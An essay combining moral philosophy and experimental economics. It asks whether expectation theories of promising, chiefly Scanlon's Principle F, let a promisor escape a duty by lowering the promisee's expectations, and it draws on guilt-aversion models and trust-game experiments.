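# Promises that bind through expectations, and the incentive to change what the promisee believes

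## How a promise can bind through what the promisee expects

A promise is a commitment by one person, the promisor, to another, the promisee, to do or not do something. Almost everyone thinks that people ought to keep their promises, but philosophers have argued for centuries about why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), this duty differs from a duty such as not harming people because the promisor owes it only to the promisee and has it only by choosing to promise. David Hume, in his *Treatise* of 1739–40, found the idea of creating a duty at will so mysterious that he compared it to transubstantiation.

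According to expectation theories, a promise binds because it leads the promisee to expect performance, to rely on it or to trust in it, and a promisor who fails to perform lets that person down. This account is less mysterious because it doesn't give words a special power to bind. But it also seems to let promisors escape their obligations by changing what the promisee believes.

Suppose that on Monday Ruth promises to drive Tom to the airport on Saturday morning, but by Thursday she would rather sleep in. If her duty is only to avoid disappointing Tom's expectations, she can meet it either by driving him or by making sure that by Saturday he no longer expects her to. She might call to say that she probably won't make it, complain about her car's gearbox, or turn up late for him all week. If Tom then stops expecting a ride and takes a taxi, she hasn't disappointed his expectations. Most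 people would say that she still broke her promise, and an expectation theorist has to either explain why she did or accept that she didn't.

### Three families of theory

Most theories of promising belong to one of three families, and Tom's change of mind matters to only one of them.

Normative power theorists hold that people can bind themselves simply by declaring that they do. H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz revived this idea in the twentieth century, and its defenders now disagree mainly about why people should have this power. Raz points to the control it gives people over their lives. Shiffrin ties it to the ability to conduct close relationships on equal terms, while Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, appeals to an interest in having authority over what other people do. On all of these views, Ruth's phone call does not change her obligation unless Tom releases her from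 it.

Social practice theorists start from the custom of promising. For John Rawls, the custom's central rule is that whoever says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances is to do X, barring certain excuses. Fairness then forbids people who benefit from a just practice from ignoring its rules. The rule refers to what Ruth said on Monday, so Tom's state of mind on Saturday is again irrelevant. These theories have a different weakness. If breaking a promise is free-riding on a practice, everyone who upholds the practice has the same complaint. But as van Roojen stresses in *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, the apology goes to Tom, and only he can forgive Ruth.

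Expectation theorists say Tom is the victim because the expectation was his. They include Jeremy Bentham, Henry Sidgwick and several philosophers working today, who disagree about what the promisee must contribute. For Judith Jarvis Thomson, a promise is an invitation to rely, which means planning around the act as well as believing it will happen. Friedrich and Southwood (2011), in *Promises and Trust*, treat it as an invitation to trust, which includes some faith in the promisor's character. T. M. Scanlon, whose version has drawn the most discussion, requires only that the promisee wants assurance and gets it. All of them hold that the duty is owed to Tom because of his state of mind, which seems to let Ruth escape the duty by changing what he believes.

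### Scanlon's four principles

Scanlon set out his theory most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to contractualism, the moral theory behind it, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of rules for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. He applies this test to the expectations that people raise about their own future behaviour, working from simpler wrongs to promising.

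*Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification* (Zhang 2015) retells an example in which two hunters stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's weapon on his side. One leads the other to expect a fair exchange, gets his own weapon back and walks away. He has done wrong even though they share no practice of promising. **Principle M** forbids this kind of manipulation. Under it, nobody may get another person to do something by leading that person to expect a return favour he doesn't intend to do, when he can foresee that the other will lose significantly by it.

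**Principle D** extends the point from deceit to carelessness. It requires a person to take due care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations about what she will do, when she has good reason to think that relying on those expectations would cause them significant loss.

**Principle L** applies once someone has led another person to expect an act, whether on purpose or through negligence. If the first person has good reason to believe that the other will lose significantly if the act doesn't happen, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. In Zhang's example, a speaker says, without promising, that they have tomorrow off and should be able to give someone a lift to the airport, then discovers that they have to work. Saying nothing would be wrong, but a timely warning is enough.

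**Principle F**, for fidelity, is the one that explains promises. It has six conditions, which in Ruth's case come to this:

1. Ruth voluntarily and intentionally leads Tom to expect that she will drive him unless he consents to her not doing so.
2. She knows that he wants assurance of this.
3. She acts in order to give him that assurance, and has good reason to believe that she has succeeded.
4. Tom knows that she has these beliefs and intentions.
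5. Ruth intends him to know this, and knows that he does.
6. Tom knows that she has this knowledge and this intention.

When all six conditions hold, Ruth must drive him unless he consents to her not doing so or she has some special justification. The last three conditions ensure that the whole transaction is in the open between them. In a later version, quoted in Thomsen's *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (2011), Scanlon added that the promisor must act without objectionable constraint and with an adequate understanding of the situation.

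F covers more than promises, since people can give firm assurances without promising. What a promise adds, for Scanlon, is roughly the words "Trust me", by which the speaker acknowledges that failing to act would now be wrong. (Critics see a circle here, because Tom's expectation seems to rest on a duty that rests on his expectation.)

Only F requires a person to do the promised act. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, states that under the other principles a person may warn or compensate instead. This is right for L but needs a small adjustment for M and D, because they govern how people raise expectations in the first place. Someone who deceives another person can still prevent the loss by warning him in time, but he has already acted wrongly. Neither M nor D requires him to do the favour. Unlike F, the other three principles also mention significant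 loss.

So F goes well beyond the other three and needs its own defence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, Daniel Markovits asks why a promisor who was honest and careful at the start may not change her mind when circumstances change, since she has neither manipulated anyone nor been negligent.

Owens strengthens the worry with a comparison. A man will enjoy a party only if a certain acquaintance stays away. She assures him that she won't be there, because her doctor says a vaccine will keep her in bed for the next 48 hours. If the doctor turns out to be wrong, she may go to the party, though perhaps she should warn him. If she had instead assured him by declaring that she intended to stay away, she might well have to stay away. He wanted the same information in both cases and may have felt more secure with the medical prediction.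 Scanlon does, in effect, limit F to declared intentions, but Owens doubts that an interest in knowing what will happen can justify the limit. I think the comparison seriously damages any theory that explains the obligation by the strength of the expectation alone.

### Assurance without reliance

Scanlon's own defence of F rests on a case he calls Guilty Secret. A visitor arrives at a university for a term and runs into Harold, an acquaintance from years ago. Harold is extremely ashamed of a youthful indiscretion that the visitor thinks trivial, and he asks the visitor to promise not to mention it. Telling the story would be unkind even without the promise, since it would hurt Harold for no good reason, but the promise adds a further reason why telling it would be wrong.

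Harold gives up no plan and spends no money because of the promise, and he would have behaved the same way without it. He has not relied on it, so L has no reliance loss to prevent. He does have assurance, a settled confidence that the visitor will keep quiet. Lewinsohn's *Limited Assurance* (2021) identifies the appeal to assurance as the advantage of Scanlon's theory over its recent relatives, because it explains how a promisor can owe performance to someone who trusted her but did not act on that trust.

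As Thomsen reports Scanlon's view, Harold mainly has reason to want the story to stay untold. Assurance is valuable to him partly because it lets him stop worrying, but that matters less. If a drug calmed him while the visitor gossiped, he would get only the less important part of what he asked for.

Scanlon weighs this interest against the burden on promisors, which he considers slight. Anyone who wants to stay free can say at the outset, "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind", and F will not apply.

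### Two kinds of duty

Ruth's way out depends on which of two kinds of duty she has. A *current-expectation duty* depends for its existence or strength on what the promisee expects now. If on Thursday Tom stops expecting the lift, the duty weakens or disappears that day. A *fixed duty* begins with the promise and lasts until the promisor performs, is released or has a recognised excuse, whatever the promisee later believes.

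Scanlon's wording of F is much closer to a fixed duty. Its six conditions describe what passes between Ruth and Tom on Monday, and none requires Tom to go on expecting anything. After that, only Tom's consent or a special justification releases Ruth. Lewinsohn lists the justifications that Scanlon recognises: immoral promises, emergencies, threats, paternalistic cases and cases of permission. The list does not include cases where the promisee has merely stopped expecting the act. Scanlon also denies that a later warning always releases the promisor. F differs from a fixed duty only at the start, because its duty arises once the promisor has created an expectation, and Scanlon accepts that a promise nobody believes creates no duty under F.

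The rationale for the duty supports the opposite conclusion. Zhang classes Scanlon's theory as a "protection view", on which the duty exists to protect something valuable, in this case the promisee's assurance. By Saturday Tom has no assurance left, so Ruth would not be protecting it by turning up, though she would give him a pleasant surprise.

Scanlon argues that saying "I promise" strengthens the listener's expectation, which in turn strengthens the duty. He calls this "a kind of moral multiplier effect". Owens observes that the effect also works in reverse, since a speaker who adds "but I don't promise" weakens the expectation and so removes the duty. Scanlon is discussing words that accompany the original statement. Still, if the duty grows with Tom's confidence on Monday, some further argument is needed to show that it cannot shrink with his confidence on Thursday.

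Scanlon could answer that peace of mind was never what mattered most, and that Tom still has reason to want the lift on Saturday. This answer is weaker than it might seem, because Tom would have wanted the lift even if Ruth had never promised it, and he would then have had no claim on her.

A better answer is that a reason to protect someone's assurance is also a reason not to destroy it. If the visitor tells Harold in the second week that he might talk after all, Harold immediately loses much of what he asked for, even if the visitor never talks. By the same reasoning, Ruth already wrongs Tom on Thursday. But a wrong done on Thursday doesn't explain why she must still get up on Saturday, as F requires.

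### Correcting a belief and manipulating it

Ruth *manipulates* Tom's belief if she changes it by giving him false or misleading grounds, or by staging evidence and hiding that she staged it. She would be manipulating him if she invented the gearbox trouble, described a real fault without mentioning that her sister has offered her a car, or turned up late all week so that he would doubt she was coming. She *honestly corrects* his belief if she openly gives him true grounds that bear on whether she will come, without slanting them, and leaves him to weigh them. Correction can be honest even if her motive is selfish. If she rings to say she has decided to sleep in, Tom's belief becomes more accurate.

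This is wider than the manipulation in Principle M, which does not apply to Ruth. M covers people who raise an expectation to get something from someone, whereas she is lowering one to avoid doing something. D forbids creating false expectations about what one will do, but the expectation she gives Tom is true, since she does stay in bed. L requires her to prevent his loss, and a call on Thursday leaves him time to book a taxi, which she could offer to pay for. The general duty not to deceive people rules out the gearbox story, but of the four principles, only F counts against the honest phone call.

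Forewarning is the most direct way to change what a promisee expects. A promisor can also press the promisee to release her, or build a reputation for being so unreliable that nobody believes her promises. Sometimes she only has to wait, because promisees forget and die, and some never find out whether she performed. If a court or other overseer decides whether she kept her word, she may gain more by influencing its beliefs than the promisee's.

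## The trust game: performing, breaking or lowering the expectation

Economists have studied a version of Ruth's problem in the laboratory, using cash instead of a lift to the airport. We can use their game to calculate what a promisor gains by persuading the promisee to expect less, and their experiments give some idea of how many people would be tempted to do this.

The standard game comes from Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises & Partnership* (2006). Two strangers, A and B, play it once. A first chooses whether to enter. If she stays out, they get $5 each. If she enters, B can either keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays her $12 unless it comes up 1. A roll pays her $10 on average, so both of them do better on average than if she had stayed out. If A ends up with nothing, she can't tell whether B refused to roll or rolled a 1.

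In some sessions B could write A a message before she chose, and many Bs promised to roll. Nothing enforced these promises, so a purely selfish B would keep the $14 whatever he had written, and an A who foresaw this would stay out.

### Putting guilt into numbers

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation of why B might roll anyway is *guilt aversion*, a dislike of giving people less than one thinks they expected. It depends on a *second-order belief*, meaning a belief about someone else's belief, since B has to go by what he thinks A expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, turned the idea into a general formula. Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2015), in *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, give its simplest form, which for B comes to this:

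B's utility = B's money − θ × max(0, what A expected − what A gets)

The guilt weight θ measures how much B minds each dollar of A's disappointment. At 0 he is selfish, and at 1 he minds each dollar she expected but didn't get as much as losing one of his own. The "max" means he feels no better for giving her more than she expected.

If A thinks B will roll with probability τ, she expects 10τ dollars. If B keeps the money, she gets nothing, so his utility is 14 − 10θτ. Rolling gives him 10, so he rolls whenever 10θτ is more than 4. By promising to roll, B can raise τ and so lower his own utility from keeping the money. A promise with no legal force could therefore still lead him to roll.

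This is Charness and Dufwenberg's simplified version, which treats a roll as a sure $10 for A. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's full formula leaves out the one case in six in which A would have got nothing even if B had rolled. This reduces B's guilt by a sixth but doesn't change any of the comparisons below.

Guilt aversion is a motive, whereas Ruth's problem was about a duty. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, admit that a philosopher might object that people usually feel guilty about something they already believe to be wrong. The guilt therefore can't be what makes it wrong. The formula can still model an agent who accepts a duty not to disappoint people, with θ standing for how seriously the agent takes that duty.

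### What it is worth to lower the expectation

Suppose B has a guilt weight of 1 and A is 80% confident that B will roll. Rolling gives B 10, and keeping the money gives him 14 minus 8 for guilt, or 6, so he keeps his promise.

Suppose B talks A's confidence down to 30% after she has entered, at a cost to him of k dollars in effort or embarrassment. If he then keeps the money, he gets 14 − 3 − k, or 11 − k, which beats rolling whenever k is less than 1. A gets nothing, as she would if he had broken his promise without a word, and the only difference is that she expected less. B's utility is the same whether he lowered her expectations by admitting that he was tempted or by lying to her, unless k differs between the two.

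B's gain could easily be larger. With a guilt weight of 1, he rolls only if he thinks A is more than 40% confident that he will. If A knows this about him, then once he has lowered her confidence to 30%, she should realise that he will no longer roll, and her confidence should drop to zero. He would then get 14 − k and would gain from lowering at any cost below $4. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that a promise can start a self-fulfilling rise in trust, since each increase in A's confidence gives B more reason to roll. A fall in her confidence can reinforce itself in the same way, by giving him less reason to roll.

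How much B gains depends on his guilt weight. At 0.3 he breaks his promise anyway, because keeping the money gives him 14 − 2.4 = 11.6. Talking A down to 30% would reduce his guilt by $1.50 and cost A no money. At a guilt weight of 2, he would have to get her below 20% before he preferred to keep the money. So in this example the incentive does harm when B feels enough guilt to keep his promise at A's original expectation, but little enough that he would break it once he had lowered that expectation.

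Before A enters, however, B wants her to trust him. If she cares only about her average winnings, she gives up the sure $5 only when she is more than 50% confident that he will perform. Lowering her confidence to 30% at that stage would keep her out and leave B with 5 − k instead of the 10 he could have had. He does best if she trusts him until she enters and doubts him immediately afterwards.

B can also infer something about A's confidence from her decision to enter. If she gives up $5, she presumably thinks there is at least an even chance that he will roll, so he should expect at least 5θ of guilt if he lets her down. Attanasi and colleagues therefore distinguish B's estimate of her confidence before she moves from his estimate afterwards. By this reasoning, any B with a guilt weight above 0.8 will roll once A enters, unless he can first lower her confidence.

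Bad news is no use to A because she cannot leave once she is in. It is more useful to Tom, who can still book a taxi on Thursday.

### Which expectation counts

The analysis so far assumes that B's guilt depends on what A expects when B acts. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definition, B instead lets A down if she gets less than she "expected to get before play started". If A expected $8 at that point, B lets her down by giving her less, even if he has since talked her down.

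| What B does | Guilt from A's expectation now | Guilt from A's expectation when he promised |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps the money | 6 | 6 |
| Lowers her confidence to 30%, then keeps the money | 11 − k | 6 − k |

With the earlier date, B never gains by lowering A's expectation, because doing so costs him k dollars and leaves his guilt unchanged. This holds whatever his guilt weight and however confident A was at first.

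If B's message counts as part of play, though, "before play started" means before A read his promise. Suppose the promise raised her expectation from 30% to 80%. If guilt is measured from 30%, B's guilt would be the same as if he had never promised. Charness and Dufwenberg avoid this problem by treating the messages as coming before the game. Guilt has to be measured from what A expected just after the promise if the promise is to matter and B is to gain nothing by lowering her expectation later.

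This gives B a nearly fixed duty, although its strength still depends on how much A believed him at the time. It also protects him if A deliberately raises the stakes afterwards.

The drawback of tying guilt to A's expectations at the time of the promise is that B has to remember them. Suppose two B's have both promised to roll, and each faces an A who has entered and is now 30% confident. The money is the same. One A has been at 30% since the promise, while the other started at 80% and B lowered her confidence. If guilt depends on present expectations, keeping the money is worth 11 to both B's. If it depends on expectations at the time of the promise, keeping the money is still worth 11 to the first B, who keeps it, but only 6 to the second, who should roll. An agent that looks only at what people believe now, whether a person or an artificial agent trained with a guilt term, can't tell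 the two cases apart. People also have a motive to misremember how much they led someone to hope for.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg model another kind of guilt that the earlier date does not fix. Some people mind being blamed more than they mind disappointing someone, so they care what the other person will conclude afterwards. Suppose A was 80% confident and receives nothing. By Bayes' rule, she should think it 60% likely that B kept the money and 40% likely that the die came up 1. A blame-averse B benefits from that 40% and wants it to be larger. In one of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, two people can each steal from a third, who sees only that her money has gone. For a certain range of guilt weights, neither steals if they mind her loss, but at least one is tempted if they mind only her blame, because she can't be sure who did it. Someone who minds only blame therefore has more reason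 to obscure the evidence afterwards than to lower expectations beforehand.

### Do promisors respond to expectations?

Lowering an expectation tempts only someone who would then feel less bound. Charness and Dufwenberg looked for such people among 230 pairs at the University of California, Santa Barbara. After everyone had chosen, they asked each A to guess what share of B's had rolled, and each B to guess the average guess of the A's who had entered. They paid participants for accurate guesses.

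The share of B's who rolled was 44% without messages and 67% when B's could write to A. In a version that paid each player $7 if A stayed out, the share rose from 25% without messages to 49% with messages from B. Messages from A to B had no significant effect. Across the two versions in which B's could write, 38 of the 48 who promised to roll did so (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who did not promise (33%). B's who rolled also thought that A expected more of them. In the $5 version with messages from B, their average guess was 73%, compared with 45% among B's who kept the money.

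Guilt aversion would produce this pattern, but it has other possible causes. Someone who has decided to roll may assume that most people would, and that A's expect it. His choice would then shape his belief about what A expects, instead of the other way round. Charness and Dufwenberg accept that their design can't rule this out.

Guilt alone also seems too weak to explain the 46-point gap in rolling between B's who promised and B's who did not. Those who promised estimated A's confidence at 63%, against 55% for those who made no promise. For a B with a guilt weight of 1, that difference of about 8 points adds only about 84 cents of guilt. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, since people who already mean to roll have more reason to promise it, and part may come from the promise itself.

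Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the promise from the expectation by switching partners. The 192 participants in Jena, Germany, played eight rounds, each with someone new. In every round, two people exchanged short messages before the computer made one of them the decider, who could keep €14 or take €10 and roll for the recipient. They usually promised each other to roll. In half the pairs, the decider then got a different recipient before choosing. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation, but recipients did not know whether it had happened. A recipient who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect a roll whether or not the switch had happened, and the decider knew this.

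Deciders who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time for the person they had promised, but 54% of the time for a stranger who had received someone else's promise. Yet they thought the two recipients had nearly the same expectations, with average estimates of 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the estimates was not statistically significant.

In Vanberg's experiment, deciders who had made a promise to someone else thought that strangers who had received no promise expected a good deal less (0.62) than strangers who had received one, but still rolled for them 52% of the time. This clear fall in what the recipient seemed to expect went with a change of 2 percentage points in how often deciders rolled, while replacing a decider's own promisee with someone else's went with a change of 19. The group without a promise is small (56 decisions), and Vanberg's main tests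 rest on only six independent sessions, but these results are poor support for the idea that people meet any expectation they happen to know about.

Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. An expectation theorist can reply that Scanlon's Principle F protects assurance that the promisor has deliberately given, and a decider who switched partners had given the new recipient no such assurance. Vanberg's results count heavily against guilt aversion in its general form, but much less against the view that people feel bound by expectations they raised themselves.

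### When the expectation falls after the promise

To test that view, Ederer and Stremitzer varied the expectation while keeping each promisor with the same promisee. Their participants were 280 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. One player, the dictator, sent a free-form message to a recipient, who could then opt out, in which case both got $2. If the recipient stayed in, the computer picked one of two random devices to determine whether the dictator could pay anything. The chance that she could pay was five in six with the reliable device and one in six with the unreliable one. Both players learned which device was in use, but only the dictator learned whether she could actually pay. She could then give nothing, the full $12 at a cost to herself of $4, or one of three amounts in between.

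A dictator who was able to pay might therefore have made the same promise to a recipient with good reason to hope for a lot or to one whose hopes had just fallen sharply. Ederer and Stremitzer asked each dictator what she would do under each device.

Dictators who had promised to pay something gave $7.08 on average under the reliable device and $6.48 under the unreliable one. Among those who had made no promise, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that people mind disappointing an expectation only when their own promise supports it. They call this *conditional guilt aversion*, and it would explain why Vanberg found no effect for strangers.

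This experiment comes closest to Ruth's Thursday. The expectation falls after the promise and before performance, and dictators give less as a result. Ederer and Stremitzer also knowingly differ from Battigalli and Dufwenberg on when the expectation counts, because their model uses the recipient's "current expectation". A dictator who fits the model would gain from lowering that expectation.

The effect is small, however. Promisors thought that recipients expected about $7.18 under the reliable device and $1.28 under the unreliable one, a difference of almost $6, yet they gave only 60 cents less under the unreliable device. Anyone who simply matched the recipient's expectation would have cut nearly the whole payment. Dictators also varied a good deal. When Ederer and Stremitzer fitted their model to 104 of them, just under half showed no guilt aversion, while about a quarter seemed to care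 enough to match the expectation fully.

The result may not carry over to Ruth, for two reasons. Chance lowered the recipient's expectations, so the dictator had done nothing to be ashamed of. And a recipient who learned that the device was unreliable could still believe that the dictator would pay if she were able to. Ederer and Stremitzer note that guilt might depend on this belief about the promisor's faithfulness, which the device need not affect. Ruth's phone call would undermine that belief. She might feel freer afterwards because she had been open with Tom, or guiltier because she had caused the doubt herself. We can't tell which from the laboratory result.

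### Three effects in one story

Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, gave up real stakes for more control. They recruited 783 people online and asked them to imagine being out of town and telling a seller that they would buy a $100 product on their return. Some had promised to buy it. Others had said that they planned to but couldn't promise. The story then stated how likely the seller thought it was that the buyer would come back: 0%, 50% or 100%. Finally, another seller offered an equivalent product for $85. Participants rated how likely they would be to switch, and Mischkowski and colleagues converted the answers into a likelihood of buying from the original seller. These are the averages for the 705 people who answered all the comprehension questions correctly:

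| | Seller expects 0% | Seller expects 50% | Seller expects 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Promise | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Mischkowski and colleagues found three separate effects:

- **Promising as such.** A promise raised the likelihood by 26 percentage points even when the seller was sure that the buyer would not keep it.
- **Expectations as such.** Without a promise, moving the seller from certain doubt to certain trust raised it by 20 points.
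- **Interaction.** After a promise, the same move in the seller's expectations added a further 9 points. This is the least secure of the findings: it was significant at the 5% level in the main regression but only at the 10% level in a test that made fewer assumptions.

A seller who held a promise and expected nothing did slightly better (0.37) than a seller who had no promise and felt certain (0.30).

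Mischkowski and colleagues compare their participants with a "Scanlonian" promisor, who cares about an expectation only if a promise produced it and ignores a promise that produced none. Many participants did not fit this description, because they felt somewhat bound by promises that nobody believed and by expectations they had told the seller not to form. This finding is about how people feel, so a Scanlonian can answer that some of them feel bound when they aren't. The participants also had no money at stake, so keeping their word cost them nothing.

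For Ruth, the interesting figure is the drop along the bottom row. After a promise, the likelihood of buying was 30 points lower when the seller had no faith in the buyer than when the seller was certain. If a promisor could change the seller's mind in that way, she might well find it easier to take the cheaper offer. But in the story the seller forms a view "immediately" on hearing the promise, so the doubting seller never believed it. Someone who thinks a promise creates a fixed duty if it is believed at the start could give exactly these answers and still not be swayed by a later loss of faith.

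### Experiments in which expectations hardly matter

Other experiments found little or no response to expectations. In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) asked recipients to guess how much they would get, then showed each guess to the person making the decision. This avoided the problem that people who intend to be generous may assume that others expect it. The recipients didn't know that their guesses would be shown to anyone, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

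They ran this test three times, with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. In a dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money with another, the correlation between the recipient's guess and the gift was −0.08. In a trust game, where the first player could send money that was then multiplied by five, the correlation was 0.09. In a close copy of Charness and Dufwenberg's game it was −0.07, and B's who rolled had seen slightly lower guesses on average than B's who did not. The copy had only 44 pairs, too few to rule out a moderate effect, but three results so close to zero are hard to dismiss.

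Balafoutas and Fornwagner found in *The limits of guilt* (2017) that an average effect of zero can hide people who respond to expectations in opposite ways. They asked 108 dictators in Innsbruck how much of €16 they would give for each expectation the recipient might have. On average, gifts rose with the expectation until the recipient expected half the money, peaked there at €3.75, and then fell. Over the whole range, the correlation between expectations and gifts was almost exactly zero.

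About 18% of dictators gave steadily more to people who expected more. Another 20% gave steadily less, and 20% gave more up to some point and less beyond it. The rest gave nothing, gave a constant amount or followed no clear pattern. Balafoutas and Fornwagner suspect that dictators resent people who ask for too much, but say they can't be sure of the motive. They also discuss earlier work suggesting that some people enjoy giving a pleasant surprise.

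If promisors are similar, lowering a promisee's hopes would weaken the obligation for some promisors and strengthen it for others. An unreasonable demand is less likely after a promise, because the promisor has said what the other person may expect. Someone who promised €8, for example, can hardly call the recipient greedy for expecting €8.

Stringhi (2026) tested guilt aversion against a dislike of unequal outcomes in a trust game at Bocconi University, with 64 first movers and 64 second movers. If the first mover stopped, both players got €4. If the first mover continued, the second mover could either share, which gave each player €8, or take €11 and leave the first mover with nothing. For half the participants, Stringhi doubled the first mover's payoffs, so sharing gave the first mover €16 but the second mover still €8.

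If guilt were the only motive, doubling what the first mover stands to lose should make sharing more common, because it halves the guilt weight that a second mover needs in order to share, for any given belief about what the other expects. Sharing instead fell from 44.1% to 20.3%. Second movers also thought that their partners expected sharing less often, with the average estimate falling from 35% to 20%. Guilt aversion can't explain the drop in sharing even with these lower estimates, because 20% of €16 is still slightly more than 35% of €8. The second movers apparently disliked giving someone else twice as much as they kept, which fits an aversion to inequality.

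These three sets of experiments count against the idea that people generally try to live up to what others expect, and so against the broadest form of guilt aversion. But none of them involved a promise, so they don't conflict with Ederer and Stremitzer's finding that people give some weight to expectations that rest on their own promise.

*Promises as Commitments* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2012) did include promises, and its result is harder to explain by expectations. Its 216 participants in Tilburg played Charness and Dufwenberg's game with messages from B, but each message had only a 50% chance of reaching A, and B learned whether it had arrived before choosing. Among B's whose messages never arrived, 39% of those who had written a promise rolled, compared with 11% of those who had not. An undelivered promise can't have changed what A expected, and B's who had written one did not think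 that A expected more of them.

Ismayilov and Potters take this as evidence that people dislike breaking their word even when nobody received it. The obvious alternative is that trustworthy people write more promises. Ismayilov and Potters reply that some B's wrote no promise and apparently rolled only if their message arrived. Writing a promise would have made A more likely to enter, so those B's should have written one unless breaking it would have bothered them even if it was never delivered. The argument is ingenious, but it assumes a lot of strategic foresight in a game people played once, and the 11% is 2 people out of 18, so selection could still explain much of the gap.

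Among B's who had promised, 59% rolled when their message was delivered, 20 points more than when it was not. But delivery also raised rolling among B's who had promised nothing, from 11% to 45%, so some of what looks like respect for a promisee's expectations may just be the effect of having made contact with someone.

### Paying to stop someone expecting anything

In these experiments the expectations came from the participants, from chance or from the wording of a story. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let people pay to control another person's expectations. They gave each dictator $10 to divide with a recipient who did not yet know about the game, then offered the dictator the option of leaving with $9. If the dictator left, the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been money to divide.

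About a third of the dictators took the $9. A selfish person should have refused, because staying in the game and giving nothing pays $10. So should a person who cared about the recipient's income, because staying in and giving $1 leaves the dictator with the same $9 and the recipient with a dollar more. The exit appeals to someone who doesn't want to give but also doesn't want to disappoint. For example, a dictator with a guilt weight of 1 might think that a recipient who knew about the game would expect $3. Giving $3 would leave her with $7. Keeping all $10 would also be worth $7 to her, after subtracting $3 for guilt, while the exit would give her $9 without guilt.

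Dana, Cain and Dawes also ran a version in which the recipient would never learn about the game even if the dictator stayed in, and almost nobody paid to leave. So the exit was attractive because it affected what the recipient believed. The experiment doesn't show which beliefs mattered, since the dictators may have worried about looking mean as well as about letting someone down. Ellingsen and colleagues list it among the evidence that people care about what others think of them.

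This is the clearest sign that the incentive is real, at least for a sizeable minority. These dictators paid a dollar to influence what another person believed when they could have given that person the dollar. But they had promised nothing, and they prevented an expectation from forming, whereas Ruth would be taking away an expectation she had created. Someone might readily leave a dictator game and still find it shabby to talk a friend out of trusting a promise.

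None of these experiments let promisors lower an expectation after they had promised, so none tests the incentive directly. Charness and Dufwenberg's game could do so if, after A had entered, the experimenter let some B's, picked at random, pay a small fee to send her a second message. The experimenter would then compare how often B's with and without this option rolled. If those with the option rolled less often, some of them would have used the message to escape a promise they would otherwise have kept. The number who paid would be a poor measure of this, because a B who had already decided to keep the money might pay just to be honest about it.

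## Warning the promisee that you will not perform

Ruth's simplest way to lower Tom's expectations is to call him on Thursday and say that she isn't coming. If she had only told him what she was likely to do, this would usually be enough, because people whose plans change owe each other some notice and perhaps an apology. An expectation theorist has to explain why a promisor owes more than that, since Tom no longer has a false expectation once Ruth has called.

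### The seat on the coach

Owens compares the duties using an example in which an organiser has hired a coach to take people to an anti-war demonstration on Saturday. On Friday she asks a man whether to keep him a seat. He thinks the war is wrong, but he wants to read Saturday's newspapers before making up his mind. He tells her that he will very probably come and that she can reasonably keep him a seat, but that he hasn't decided yet.

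This is a *prediction*, and it gives him three duties. He mustn't deceive her, for instance by saying it just to get rid of her. He must have good grounds for it, so if he knows that he always drops politics when something more amusing comes up, he must allow for that. And if he reads the morning papers and decides that the war is justified, he must warn her in time to fill the seat. He doesn't have to march, but if he fails in these duties he may owe compensation, perhaps a donation to the anti-war movement. It should match what she lost by relying on him, not what his presence at the march would have been worth.

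Suppose instead that a newspaper strike leaves him nothing to wait for, so he decides on Friday and announces that he is going. If he is only reporting his *intention*, his duties are the same as before. He must be sincere, not mislead her about how likely he is to follow through, and warn her if he changes his mind.

Suppose he rings early on Saturday to say he has changed his mind, and the organiser gives his seat to someone on a waiting list. If he had only predicted that he would go, or said that he intended to, he would have done everything he owed her. But if he *promised* to go, he still owes her his presence at the demonstration unless she releases him, even though the coach is full and she has lost no money.

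People also acquire these duties in different ways. A man who makes wild claims to an audience he knows won't believe him can still wrong credulous people who overhear him and act on what he said, even though he never meant to take on any duty to them. Owens argues that nobody can make a promise by accident like this, and that this is why a speaker can opt out of promising just by saying that he isn't promising. But someone who makes a prediction and adds "but don't count on it" escapes responsibility only to the extent that he is withdrawing the prediction.

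### When the warning comes

The effect of Ruth's warning depends on when she gives it. Under Principle L, she must take reasonable steps to prevent significant loss to someone she has led to expect something, while under Principle F she must do what she assured him she would do unless he consents to her not doing it.

She could add a disclaimer when she gives the assurance on Monday: "I firmly intend to drive you, but I don't promise." F then doesn't apply, but L still does, because Tom may sensibly plan on the lift anyway. If he would lose a lot by relying on it, she has to tell him when her plans change.

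She could instead promise on Monday afternoon and ring Tom that evening, before he has made any arrangements, to say she won't drive him. L requires nothing more of her, since he has most of the week to book a taxi and is no worse off than if she had never promised. F still requires her to drive him.

By Friday, a warning may be too late to prevent Tom's loss, because he has turned down a lift from his brother and every taxi is taken. L may then require Ruth to find him another way to the airport, to compensate him or, if nothing else would work, to drive him herself. Owens similarly accepts that someone who made a prediction on weak evidence may have to make it come true if neither a warning nor compensation is practicable. But such a duty derives from the duty to prevent harm, so Ruth's disappears if Tom's brother turns out to be free after all.

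| When Ruth speaks up | What L requires | What F requires |
|---|---|---|
| While giving the assurance | A later warning, if Tom would lose significantly by relying on her | Nothing |
| After promising, before Tom relies | The warning is enough | The lift, unless Tom consents |
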